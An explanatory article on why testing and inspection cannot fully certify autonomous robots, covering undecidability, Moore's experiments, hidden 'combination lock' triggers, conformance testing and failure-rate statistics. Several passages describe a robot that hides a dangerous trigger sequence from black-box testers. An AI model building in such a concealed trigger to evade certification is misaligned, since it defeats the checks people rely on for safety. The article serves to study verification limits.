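# Limits of testing and inspection for certifying robot trustworthiness

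## The certification question and its terms

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, runs a program to decide what to do, and acts physically without waiting for a person's instructions. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and domestic assistants. Certifying such a robot means reaching a justified verdict, before or during its use, that it meets a stated requirement, such as obeying traffic rules or never striking a person. Testing is enough to support that verdict for many engineered products. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough for autonomous robots, because these machines depend on complex decision-making software and increasingly work where a mistake can injure someone. What other methods a certifier could use, and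 how much they could establish, depends partly on engineering. It also depends on computability theory, complexity theory and statistics, which set limits on what anyone can learn about a program by reading it or running it.

Stating the certification question as a procedure makes it definite. A certifier receives a robot's design, the robot itself, some copies of it, and a limited budget of time, money and tests. The design consists of the program, any learned parameters, the circuits and the documents. Design inspection means examining these without running anything. Black-box testing means feeding the robot inputs and watching its outputs without looking inside. When the budget runs out, the certifier must answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to whether the robot meets the requirement.

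A copy is another robot, physical or simulated, with the same design and program and started in the same state. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* points out that engineers can store, copy and retrieve a robot's computational state, but not a person's. Driving examiners therefore cannot test a copy of a driver. The copy must start in the same state because robots can learn. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, note that copies of a learning robot may learn from different experiences and, after a while, may respond differently to the same situation.

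Much of the theory leaves out the third answer, "I don't know". Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, for example, equip their observer with a decision module that must return yes or no in finite time. An actual certifier is under no such obligation and can decline to approve a robot, so theorems about a judge who must always decide do not automatically apply.

### The robot as a machine that senses, computes and acts

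Reasoning about all the things a robot might do requires a model of it. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, supply a simple one, which they built for an undecidability proof. The robot repeats a single cycle. It reads a situation $s$ from its sensors, computes, and produces a behaviour $b$ through its effectors (wheels, arms, a radio). The sensors and effectors use a finite stock of signals, and each cycle takes at most a fixed number of program instructions, so the robot always responds within a bounded time. A run is the resulting sequence of situations and actions,

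$$(s_0, b_0)\,(s_1, b_1)\,(s_2, b_2)\ldots$$

and it may continue without end. Each new situation depends on the surroundings and also on what the robot has done already, since a robot that turned left sees different things from one that turned right. Between cycles the robot carries over an internal state, which is everything it remembers.

A simplified warehouse robot must never enter an aisle with a person in it. In each cycle, its sensors deliver one of 10 readings. Some indicate a person in the aisle ahead; the others indicate no person there, under various conditions of load and distance. Its memory is always in one of 21 internal states, and it has two actions, "enter" and "wait". Its whole design fits in a table with 21 × 10 = 210 entries. Each entry lists the action to take and the next state for one combination of state and reading. The robot and all its copies start in the same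 state, and any reading may follow any other. Working warehouse robots have far more readings and states, but these numbers are small enough to make counting possible.

A property is a requirement on runs, and the model makes the idea exact. Write $L_R$ for the set of all runs that robot $R$ can produce and $L_P$ for the set of all runs that meet requirement $P$. The robot has the property if

$$L_R \subseteq L_P,$$

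that is, if every run it could produce is an acceptable one. A single unacceptable run among the possible ones is enough for the robot to lack the property, even if that run never happens in the robot's working life. Which runs count as possible depends on where the robot will work. Engineers call the stated conditions in which an autonomous machine is meant to work its operational design domain, and a robot certified for a closed warehouse has no certificate for the street outside.

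A certifier can check a robot only against a specification, which is a precise written statement of the required property. For the warehouse robot, the specification might be that the robot never takes the action "enter" in a cycle when the sensor reading indicates a person. This is close to the original requirement but not identical, because if a person crouches behind a pallet where the sensors cannot detect them, the robot can satisfy the specification and still drive into an occupied aisle. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, makes the general point that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents what the instructor wanted.

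### Sound and complete verdicts

A verifier is any person, program or device that gives the verdict on whether a robot has a property. *No Free Checker* (2026) surveys roughly 150 verifiers for robot control policies and groups them by the source of the judgment: human judges, rules and formal methods, separately trained models, or the model under evaluation itself. The survey finds that the closer the source is to the model under evaluation, the fewer resources the verdicts take and the more frequent they become, but the harder it is to show that they reflect what the robot actually achieved.

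Two terms from logic describe how a verifier can be reliable. A verifier is sound if it never approves a robot that lacks the property, and complete if it approves every robot that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every robot is sound and one that approves every robot is complete, but neither verifier is useful. Soundness protects people near the robot, while completeness protects the maker of a good robot from refusal. The answer "don't know" counts as a failure to approve, so it never makes a verifier unsound, but giving it for a robot that has the property makes the verifier incomplete. Most of the disagreement over whether certification is possible is about how incomplete a certifier can acceptably be.

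### Three things "trustworthy" can mean

People who ask whether a robot is trustworthy may have any of three claims in mind.

The strictest claim is that the robot never violates a given property in any possible run. Black-box tests can refute this claim with one recorded violation, but they cover only the runs that took place, so they cannot establish it unless something else is known about the robot. Design inspection is better suited to establishing it. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, describes formal verification as a mathematical analysis of all of a system's behaviours. In model checking, the most common automatic kind, a program takes a model of the system and a property, and either confirms that the model satisfies the property or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. Dixon applies this to the layer of the robot that chooses goals and plans, and leaves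 out the low-level control of movement. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, observe that a proof about a machine in the real world needs a model of its environment, that any such model is incomplete, and that the verification is correct if the actual environment matches the model. Even the best proof that the robot never violates a property therefore depends on the specification and the model of the warehouse used in the proof.

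A weaker claim is that the robot violates the property less often than some stated rate, for example once in a million aisle entries. The claim needs a unit (per hour, per entry, per mission) and a setting, because the same robot will have one rate in a quiet warehouse and another in a crowded one. Tests are the natural evidence for it, provided that the test situations resemble those of use and the number of independent trials is reported. *No Free Checker* recommends giving that number beside every success rate so that readers can calculate the margin of error. Design inspection can also contribute. Luckcuck and colleagues list work that used a probabilistic model checker to analyse models of foraging robots. But a low violation rate does not mean that the robot never violates the property. Suppose the warehouse robot behaves perfectly until it meets one particular long sequence of readings,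 called a trigger, and afterwards enters any aisle. Its violation rate may be far too small to notice, but it still lacks the property. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* makes the same distinction, noting that a robot that usually completes its tasks may still have broken one of its constraints on a given occasion.

The third claim, that the robot deserves trust, is the closest to ordinary speech. *Soft Gripping* (2023), a paper on specifying soft robotic grippers, distinguishes trust, which a machine can gain or lose, from trustworthiness, which it has when it is "deserving of trust". *How Can We Trust a Robot?* describes trust as accepting vulnerability to someone because one expects their intentions or behaviour to be good. On this account, a trustworthy robot follows the moral and other social norms that make accepting this vulnerability reasonable, often quickly and in situations too varied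 for a short list of rules to cover. Tests and proofs are relevant to this claim but cannot fully establish it, since a robot that provably never enters an occupied aisle might still block a fire exit.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann treat the moral claim as a case of the strict one by making "ethical" the property. They suppose a sufficiently formalised domain of machine ethics and an observer who judges each action, and they accept that two observers may judge differently. This allows the claim to be treated mathematically, but it leaves open whether the observer's judgment is right, which is a moral question that no amount of data about the robot will answer. The formal and statistical arguments about certification therefore concern the first two claims, and apply to the third only as far as someone has turned it into a specification.

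### Undecidable problems and hard ones

An algorithm is a fixed step-by-step method that a computer could follow, and computability theory studies what algorithms can do in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts that the mathematician David Hilbert believed every mathematical problem was solvable, and that Gödel, Turing and Church showed he was wrong in the 1930s. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

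A "problem" here is a family of questions, such as "does this robot have the property?" asked of every robot in some class. A problem is undecidable if no general method gives the right answer to every question in the family, however long it runs. A single question about a single robot is not a problem in this sense. Its answer is yes or no, so one of two very short programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", is correct. The difficulty is knowing which one, and having grounds for that conclusion.

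When a method does exist, complexity theory studies how the resources it needs grow with the size $n$ of the input, here the length of the robot's description. A problem belongs to the class P, for polynomial time, if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than $n^k$ for a fixed $k$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of finding out whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1. Euclid's method needs at most about 2,000 divisions for 400-digit numbers. Factoring a single number by trying every candidate takes a number of steps proportional to the number itself, and no computer could finish this for a 400-digit number. Theorists generally treat problems in P as feasible, but $n^{100}$ is also polynomial, so a certifier needs a procedure that is also practical to run.

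NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle. Assembling a large puzzle may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at a glance that a finished one is right. coNP is the class in which a "no" answer has such a proof. "Can these pieces be assembled?" is an NP question, and "Is it impossible to assemble them?" is a coNP question, because a finished puzzle proves that the answer is no.

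Certification is lopsided in this way. If the warehouse robot can break its specification within a short run, anyone who finds that run can replay it and prove the robot unsafe in minutes. If the robot is safe, there may be no comparably short evidence of that. When the shortest violating run is itself extremely long, even replaying it takes a long time, and a larger class of problems is needed. That class, PSPACE, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The class is so large because an algorithm can reuse the same memory throughout a very long computation. For example, a program that tries every setting of a panel of 60 switches has to remember only the current setting, but at one setting a second it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

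P lies inside both NP and coNP, and both of those lie inside PSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. In complexity theory, a problem is "complete" for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it. This sense of the word is unrelated to complete verifiers. Whether P and NP differ is still unproved; Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as open on 3 December 2026. Most experts believe they differ. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

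However, the hard problems in NP are no longer expected to need exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a precise form of that expectation, was refuted in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method for a standard hard problem about logical formulas whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{\varepsilon n}$. OpenAI announced a refutation in the same month. There has been no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does no more than exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a size that no computer could store.

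### The worst case and the robot on the bench

Complexity theorists usually measure an algorithm by its worst case. If $\mathrm{time}_M(x)$ is the number of steps that algorithm $M$ takes on input $x$, then its worst-case time is

$$t_M(n) = \max\{\mathrm{time}_M(x) : |x| = n\},$$

the longest it takes on any input of size $n$. A theorem that no feasible verifier exists for some class of robots has the same character. For every feasible verifier, it asserts, there is at least one robot in the class that the verifier misjudges or fails to judge. The robot may be a different one for each verifier. It may also be a contrivance that no manufacturer would build.

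The warehouse robot illustrates how many cases such a statement covers. Each of the 210 entries in its table can hold any of 2 actions and any of 21 next states, so there are $42^{210}$ possible tables, a number with 341 digits. Many of these tables describe robots that behave identically, and the certifier is examining only one robot, which may be easy to judge. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, makes a similar point about computing in general. It argues that advances in AI and other methods already deliver most of the benefits that would follow if P equalled NP, although the formal question is unresolved.

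Measuring average difficulty requires a view of which robots are typical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* reports that the worst case is often the more reliable guide unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Such assumptions are hard to justify for robots because manufacturers choose the designs, and a manufacturer with something to hide could choose a hard case on purpose. A certifier who must accept any design has to consider the whole range. If the certifier may reject designs that are not in a prescribed form, the remaining class is smaller, and its worst case may be much milder.

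## What tests on a robot and its copies can reveal

In 1956, Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, used thought experiments to work out how much black-box tests can reveal about a machine (*Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*). Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states, as does the warehouse robot, which has 21 states, 10 inputs (sensor readings) and two outputs (actions). At each step the experimenter chooses an input and sees only the output.

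Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine about which the experimenter knows nothing in advance. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test contains $N$ inputs, a machine that behaves correctly for the first $N$ inputs and incorrectly afterwards will pass every test. Any guarantee from testing therefore rests on an assumption about the machine, usually an upper limit on its number of states.

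### One machine or several copies

Moore called it a simple experiment when the experimenter has one machine and feeds it a single sequence of inputs, choosing each input based on the outputs so far. In a multiple experiment, the experimenter has several copies of the machine and can feed each one a different sequence.

A multiple experiment can answer questions that a simple one cannot. Suppose a used robot arrives in one of three internal states, A, B or C, and the certifier wants to know which. The robot accepts two readings, 0 and 1, and its first action is the same in every case. Reading 0 takes A and B to the same next state, so if the certifier starts with 0, no later test can separate them. Starting with 1 makes A and C inseparable in the same way. With two copies, the certifier can give 0 to one and 1 to the other, and the two results together identify the original state. Moore constructed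 a four-state machine with this feature and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, since measuring one thing rules out measuring another.

A certifier who has the design normally knows the starting state, but faces the same difficulty with any change that the robot cannot undo. For example, a robot might switch permanently to a cautious mode after its first collision. With one robot, the certifier must finish every test of the normal mode before causing a collision, and can cause a first collision only once. With several copies, the certifier can try different first collisions and compare the results.

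Testing ten copies of a robot once each reveals the same information as testing one robot ten times with a reliable reset before each test. Copies are therefore most useful when a reset is unavailable. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that resets are impossible or extremely slow in some applications. Even with a reset, the tester needs to know how many states the machine has. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* recounts Gold's 1972 result that an experimenter who can reset a machine and knows its number of states can identify it in a finite time. Without that number, the experimenter can identify it only "in the limit", which means that the guesses eventually become right and stay right, but the experimenter never learns that this has happened, so a certifier in that position would not know when to approve the robot.

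### The combination lock

Even a known limit on the number of states may not help much in practice. Moore showed this with a family of machines that work like combination locks. A lock with $n$ states starts in state 1. In each state, one input moves it to the next state and every other input sends it back to state 1. It behaves differently from an ordinary machine only when it reaches state $n$, after $n-1$ correct inputs in a row. With $m$ possible inputs, there are $m^{n-1}$ different locks, one for each combination.

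The warehouse robot could contain such a lock. In states 1 to 20 it obeys its specification. Twenty correct readings in a row move it to state 21, where it stays and enters every aisle, even occupied ones. Each of the $10^{20}$ possible combinations gives a different dangerous robot, and the certifier must tell all of them apart from a harmless one that never changes its behaviour.

Each new reading completes at most one combination of 20 readings, and the first 19 complete none, so trying every combination takes more than $10^{20}$ steps. If the certifier approves the robot sooner, at least one combination remains untried. A robot with that combination would have responded to every test exactly as this one did, so the certifier would have approved it too. In *Black Box Checking* (1999), Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis used this argument to prove that the time needed to check a property of an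 unknown machine grows at least in proportion to $m^{n-1}$ in the worst case. Their result holds for every deterministic testing strategy, including those that reset the machine at will and choose each input based on earlier responses.

At 1,000 readings a second, $10^{20}$ steps take about 3 billion years. A million copies working in parallel would need about 3,000 years. Each additional state in the robot's memory multiplies the testing time by ten, so a million copies offset only six additional states. Choosing inputs at random does not solve the problem either. If the manufacturer picked the combination at random, a million copies testing for a year would have at most about one chance in 3,000 of finding it.

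The difficulty arises when the tester doesn't know the combination. Anyone who can read the robot's table can trace this lock from state to state and write down the combination. A certifier who relies only on tests and must never give a wrong verdict can reject a robot that fails, but must answer "don't know" for one that passes until the tests have covered every combination.

### What copies are good for

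With copies, a certifier can start every test on a fresh robot, so that earlier tests cannot influence later results. The certifier can also run destructive tests, such as dropping the robot, soaking it or running it until a motor burns out. Many tests can run at once, which can turn a ten-year programme into one of a few weeks. However, the certifier has to give perfect copies different inputs to learn anything new from them, because a deterministic machine in the same state with the same inputs will do the same thing.

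Simulated copies are cheaper than physical ones and often much faster. Pellen and colleagues report that learning a model of one network program took about two days on the real software, around half of it spent testing the final model. Learning the same model from a simulation took about 40 seconds. Excluding the final testing, they put the speed-up at roughly 2,000 times. A simulation can replace the robot only if it reproduces the part of the robot that causes the fault.

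Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much extra machines help in fuzzing ordinary software, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs in search of crashes and other faults. Using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs, they found that twice the machines find the same known faults in half the time. But each additional fault found within the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. They estimated the effect of extra machines by rescaling their recorded times as if the machines shared all results instantly, so a real fleet would probably do somewhat worse. The programs were real ones with accidental faults, and the pattern resembles Moore's, in that more copies speed up the easy discoveries but add only a few of the difficult ones.

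Testing many copies at once also cannot shorten a test that requires one machine to run continuously for a long time, as a fault in the Boeing 787 airliner shows. In May 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an order (Federal Register, 2015) after Boeing reported a problem found in laboratory testing. A software counter in the aircraft's generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. Each aeroplane has four main units. If all four started at the same time, they would switch off together 248 days later, and the aeroplane would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that this could lead to a loss of control. As an interim measure, it required operators to shut down the electrical power at least every 120 days.

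The counter causes a failure only after 248 days without a restart. A million fresh copies tested for a day each would accumulate more than 2,700 years of operation without reaching that point. A faithful simulation running 2,000 times faster than real time would reach it in three hours, if someone thought to run it that long. The four units also show a danger of using copies as backups. Engineers install several units so that the others can carry on when one fails, but identical units with identical histories fail together.

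The 787 case also shows that a trigger too rare to appear in tests can still matter in service, which answers a natural objection to Moore's argument. Rarity in tests implies rarity in service only if the tests resemble the machine's working life. The 787's tests might easily not have, since testers restart equipment often and an airline might leave it on for months. Any 787 that stayed powered for long enough would have reached the fault.

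### When copies stop being copies

All this reasoning assumes perfect copies, but the robots in real fleets often aren't identical. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that robots with the same control program are of the same "sort". In their model, a robot's actions depend on both its program and its current state, which includes its sensor signals. Two robots of the same sort can therefore act differently from the moment they start up.

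Manufacturing variation can make copies of a robot behave differently even though their programs are identical. For example, two cameras from the same production line may turn the same dimly lit aisle into different readings. Wear has a similar effect, as lenses get scratched and wheels slip. If a robot has a combination lock, a single different reading is enough to send it back to the start of the sequence. A tester could therefore show one robot the dangerous sequence of scenes, see nothing unusual, and wrongly conclude that the others are safe.

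Software updates divide a fleet more abruptly. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the 2015 order and required operators to install new software in the generator control units. Until every operator had installed it, two aeroplanes of the same model could be running different control software. Evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one, because a correction can introduce new faults.

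Copies of a learning robot diverge as their experiences differ, so a new copy from the factory shows only what the robot was like on its first day. A certifier can save a robot's state after a year of work and test new copies made from it, but those tests show what a robot is like after that particular year of experience.

To explore what a program does, a certifier wants copies as nearly identical as possible, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the inputs. But perfect copies give no information about how robots in a fleet vary, so a certifier who wants to find out how the fleet will perform needs robots that vary as much as the fleet does, with worn parts and different experience. How many varied robots and trials would support a stated failure rate is a statistical question, separate from Moore's.

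### Hidden states that the design does not mention

In the calculation for the lock, the certifier knew only the maximum number of states and the possible inputs. A certifier may also have the manufacturer's design, which describes every state the robot should have. Conformance testing checks whether the actual robot matches that design. The amount of testing needed depends on how many states the robot might have beyond those in the design.

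Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 independently found a systematic way to do it, now known as the W-method. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes the set of tests as

$$T = P \cdot I^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

Each test has up to three parts. The first, from $P$, is a sequence of inputs that should take the machine to one of the states in the design. The second is any sequence of up to $k+1$ inputs, where $k$ is the number of extra states the tester allows for. The third, from $W$, is a sequence whose outputs help identify the state the machine has reached. The second part adds the most tests, because the tester has to try every sequence up to that length in case one opens a lock hidden among the extra states.

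*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that if a machine has no more states than the design and passes all the tests, it must give the right outputs for every one of the infinitely many possible input sequences. The number of tests is only polynomial in the size of the design.

Peled and colleagues give the cost of the method, apart from a constant factor, as

$$l^2 \, n \, p^{\,n-l+1},$$

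where $l$ is the number of states in the design, $n$ is the largest number the real machine might have, and $p$ is the number of inputs. For the warehouse robot, $l = 21$ and $p = 10$. Taking the constant factor as 1 and assuming 1,000 readings a second, the cost grows as follows.

| Extra states allowed for | Test steps | Time on one robot | Time on a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93,000 | 93 seconds | less than a second |
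| 3 | 110 million | 29 hours | less than a second |
| 5 | 11 billion | 4 months | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 43,000 years | 16 days |
| 21 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6 million billion years | 6 billion years |

Copies are very effective in the middle rows but useless in the last one, which is a realistic case. Vaandrager and Melse note that every additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. One forgotten variable in the warehouse robot could add 21 extra states, taking the total from 21 to 42. They conclude that a tester who cannot look inside the machine usually cannot reasonably assume that there are few extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of "the uncertainty about the black-box under test", and finds that the exponential factor is unavoidable.

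Vaandrager and Melse propose assuming that every state of the machine lies within a few steps of a state the tester can reach by a route taken from the design, instead of limiting the number of extra states. They prove that several established methods, including the W-method, already detect every fault in machines that meet this assumption. For a network program with 55 known states and 13 inputs, allowing two extra steps covers faulty machines with up to 9,309 states. The same formula gives 2,111 states for the warehouse robot.

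The new assumption suits accidental mistakes better than the old one, because a stray variable may create many extra states close to the normal routes. It does not cover a lock whose final state is 20 steps from anything in the design. Black-box tests also cannot confirm that the assumption holds for a particular robot. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often it holds for real faulty systems, and Pellen and colleagues suspect that it often fails when testers work from a short list of requirements instead of a detailed design.

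### Are real robots anything like locks?

Peled and colleagues call the locks in their theorem "rather pathological" worst cases, and an engineer may likewise object that nobody builds a warehouse robot that kills when it receives a 20-digit code. They also consider machines whose next states and outputs are chosen at random. In almost all large machines of this kind, every reachable state is only a few steps away, since the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of states. If such a machine has an error, tests will almost always find it in polynomial time. But if the tests find nothing, it still takes an exponential amount of testing to be certain that the responses don't come from a larger machine.

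Neither random machines nor locks are typical of engineered systems, so evidence from real systems is more useful. Pellen and colleagues tested 77 models of actual network software and industrial controllers, which together violated their safety requirements in 310 known ways. They used black-box checking, which Peled and colleagues had proposed. In this method, a program builds a provisional model of the machine from its responses and checks the model against the requirements. If the model predicts a violation, the program tries the predicted inputs on the machine, which either confirms the violation or shows that the model needs correcting. If the model predicts no violation, the program searches for inputs to which the machine and the model respond differently, and uses them to improve the model.

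Black-box checking found 304 of the 310 violations over 50 repetitions with different random choices, and an average of 278 in each repetition. When it found a violation, it had usually learned only a small part of the machine, on average 17 states, while the average machine had 210. In one controller with 3,966 states, models with about 14 states were enough to expose five violated requirements. More conventional testing, based on the requirements alone, found 32 of 48 violations in a selected subset, while black-box checking found all 48.

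These results are strong evidence that many real faults lie near the surface, and that a certifier should expect a good testing method to find them. They are weaker evidence that deep faults are rare. The network software models were learned from the real programs in earlier experiments, so they would lack any trigger too deep for those experiments to find. The 30 industrial controllers do not have this weakness, because their code came from known state machines, but their requirements were artificially generated. All six violations that no repetition found were in that group. Pellen and colleagues say that testers can never be sure a learned model is correct without strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states.

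Some robots also lock certain functions for good reasons. A warehouse robot may accept remote commands only from someone who sends a maintenance code, which is designed so that outsiders cannot find it by trying every possibility. A certifier testing from the outside cannot find it that way either. If the robot drives safely until it receives the code and then ignores its sensors, black-box tests will almost certainly miss the fault. The better the manufacturer protects the code, the less these tests will reveal about what the robot does after someone uses it.

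## How many failure-free trials a safety claim needs

A certifier who cannot rule out a hidden trigger may still be able to show that a robot fails rarely. The claim is then a failure rate, such as fewer than one violation in a million aisle entries, and the evidence is a record of trials in conditions like those the robot will work in. A given number of trials supports the strongest claim when the robot never fails, so the failure-free case gives the minimum number of trials needed to support any claimed rate.

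### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot fails in one trial. Assume that $p$ is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent, which means that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The probability of getting through $N$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

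$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 100 clean trials, the exact limit is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. To support a claim that the warehouse robot violates its specification less than once in a million aisle entries, the certifier needs 3 million entries without a violation. At one entry a minute, that takes one robot almost six years, or 100 robots three weeks.

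The 95% confidence level describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A robot whose failure rate is above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of completing the trials without a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that a robot that passes is good. If a manufacturer submitted 100 designs that all failed at exactly the limiting rate, about five would pass.

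Failures raise the number of trials needed. After one failure in $N$ trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $4.7/N$, and after two it is about $6.3/N$, so a warehouse robot with one violation on its record needs 4.7 million entries instead of 3 million. The certifier also has to count every series of trials, because a manufacturer who discards each series that ends in a failure and starts again without repairing anything will eventually get a failure-free series from an unsafe robot.

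### From warehouse aisles to aircraft and cars

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a much stricter requirement for civil transport aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in $10^9$ hours of operation. They calculate that a critical system with exactly this failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. Supporting it with tests alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours under the rule of three, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 copies.

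Cars have a less demanding benchmark than airliners, because people die far more often in ordinary traffic. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, uses the American traffic death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

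A safety claim takes the fewest test miles when the cars have a perfect record. Real cars will be involved in some deaths, and policymakers may want an estimate of the rate or proof of an improvement. To estimate a rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about 96 failures, since the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of failures. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three goals. The last row assumes that the cars really are 20% better than human drivers and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of proving it.

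| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The smaller the improvement, the more miles it takes to detect. Detecting that cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use death and injury rates from test-driving alone to establish that the cars were safe before putting them on sale.

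### Why engineers cannot test their way to one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 examined whether better use of tests could avoid the need for so many trials. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considered a system allowed to fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour flight. Waiting for its first failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

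One possible shortcut is to use the history of repairs. Engineers test a program, correct each fault they find, and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate to predict the rate after the latest correction. Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 corrections. But the later faults are so rare that finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

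Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows in this way because engineers soon find the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. After each correction, engineers also need another long period without failures before they can be confident that the correction introduced no new fault.

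The other shortcut is to use redundant programs, test each one separately and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the programs fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task and the machine follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than independence would predict. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the engineers would then conclude that the system was far safer than it is. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed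 a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, because some inputs are harder to handle than others and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

These arguments concern very low failure rates, and testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear power that lets designers assume, at best, one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which a test rig can deliver. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*,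 the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What earlier evidence changes

The rule of three uses only the test results, but in practice the certifier has also seen the design, the development records and perhaps some proofs. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. Before the tests, the certifier judges how probable each failure rate is, and these probabilities are called the prior. The test results then raise or lower them.

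Littlewood and Strigini first work out what happens with a prior that expresses ignorance. If the software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability of survival is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and for an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have run a billion. The same prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below $3/t_0$, which matches the rule of three.

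A favourable prior shortens the tests but also reduces their influence on the verdict. In Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a certifier can conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours only if they had put that chance at 46% or more before testing. The tests therefore raise it by at most four percentage points.

Choosing a full prior is also risky, because its exact shape affects the result when there are few or no failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a single statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. Many priors fit that statement, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable verdict. Write $\theta$ for the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target $\varepsilon$. For a claim that the rate is below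 $p$, with a final confidence of 95% and no failures, the number of miles works out at approximately

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(19\,(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{p - \varepsilon}.$$

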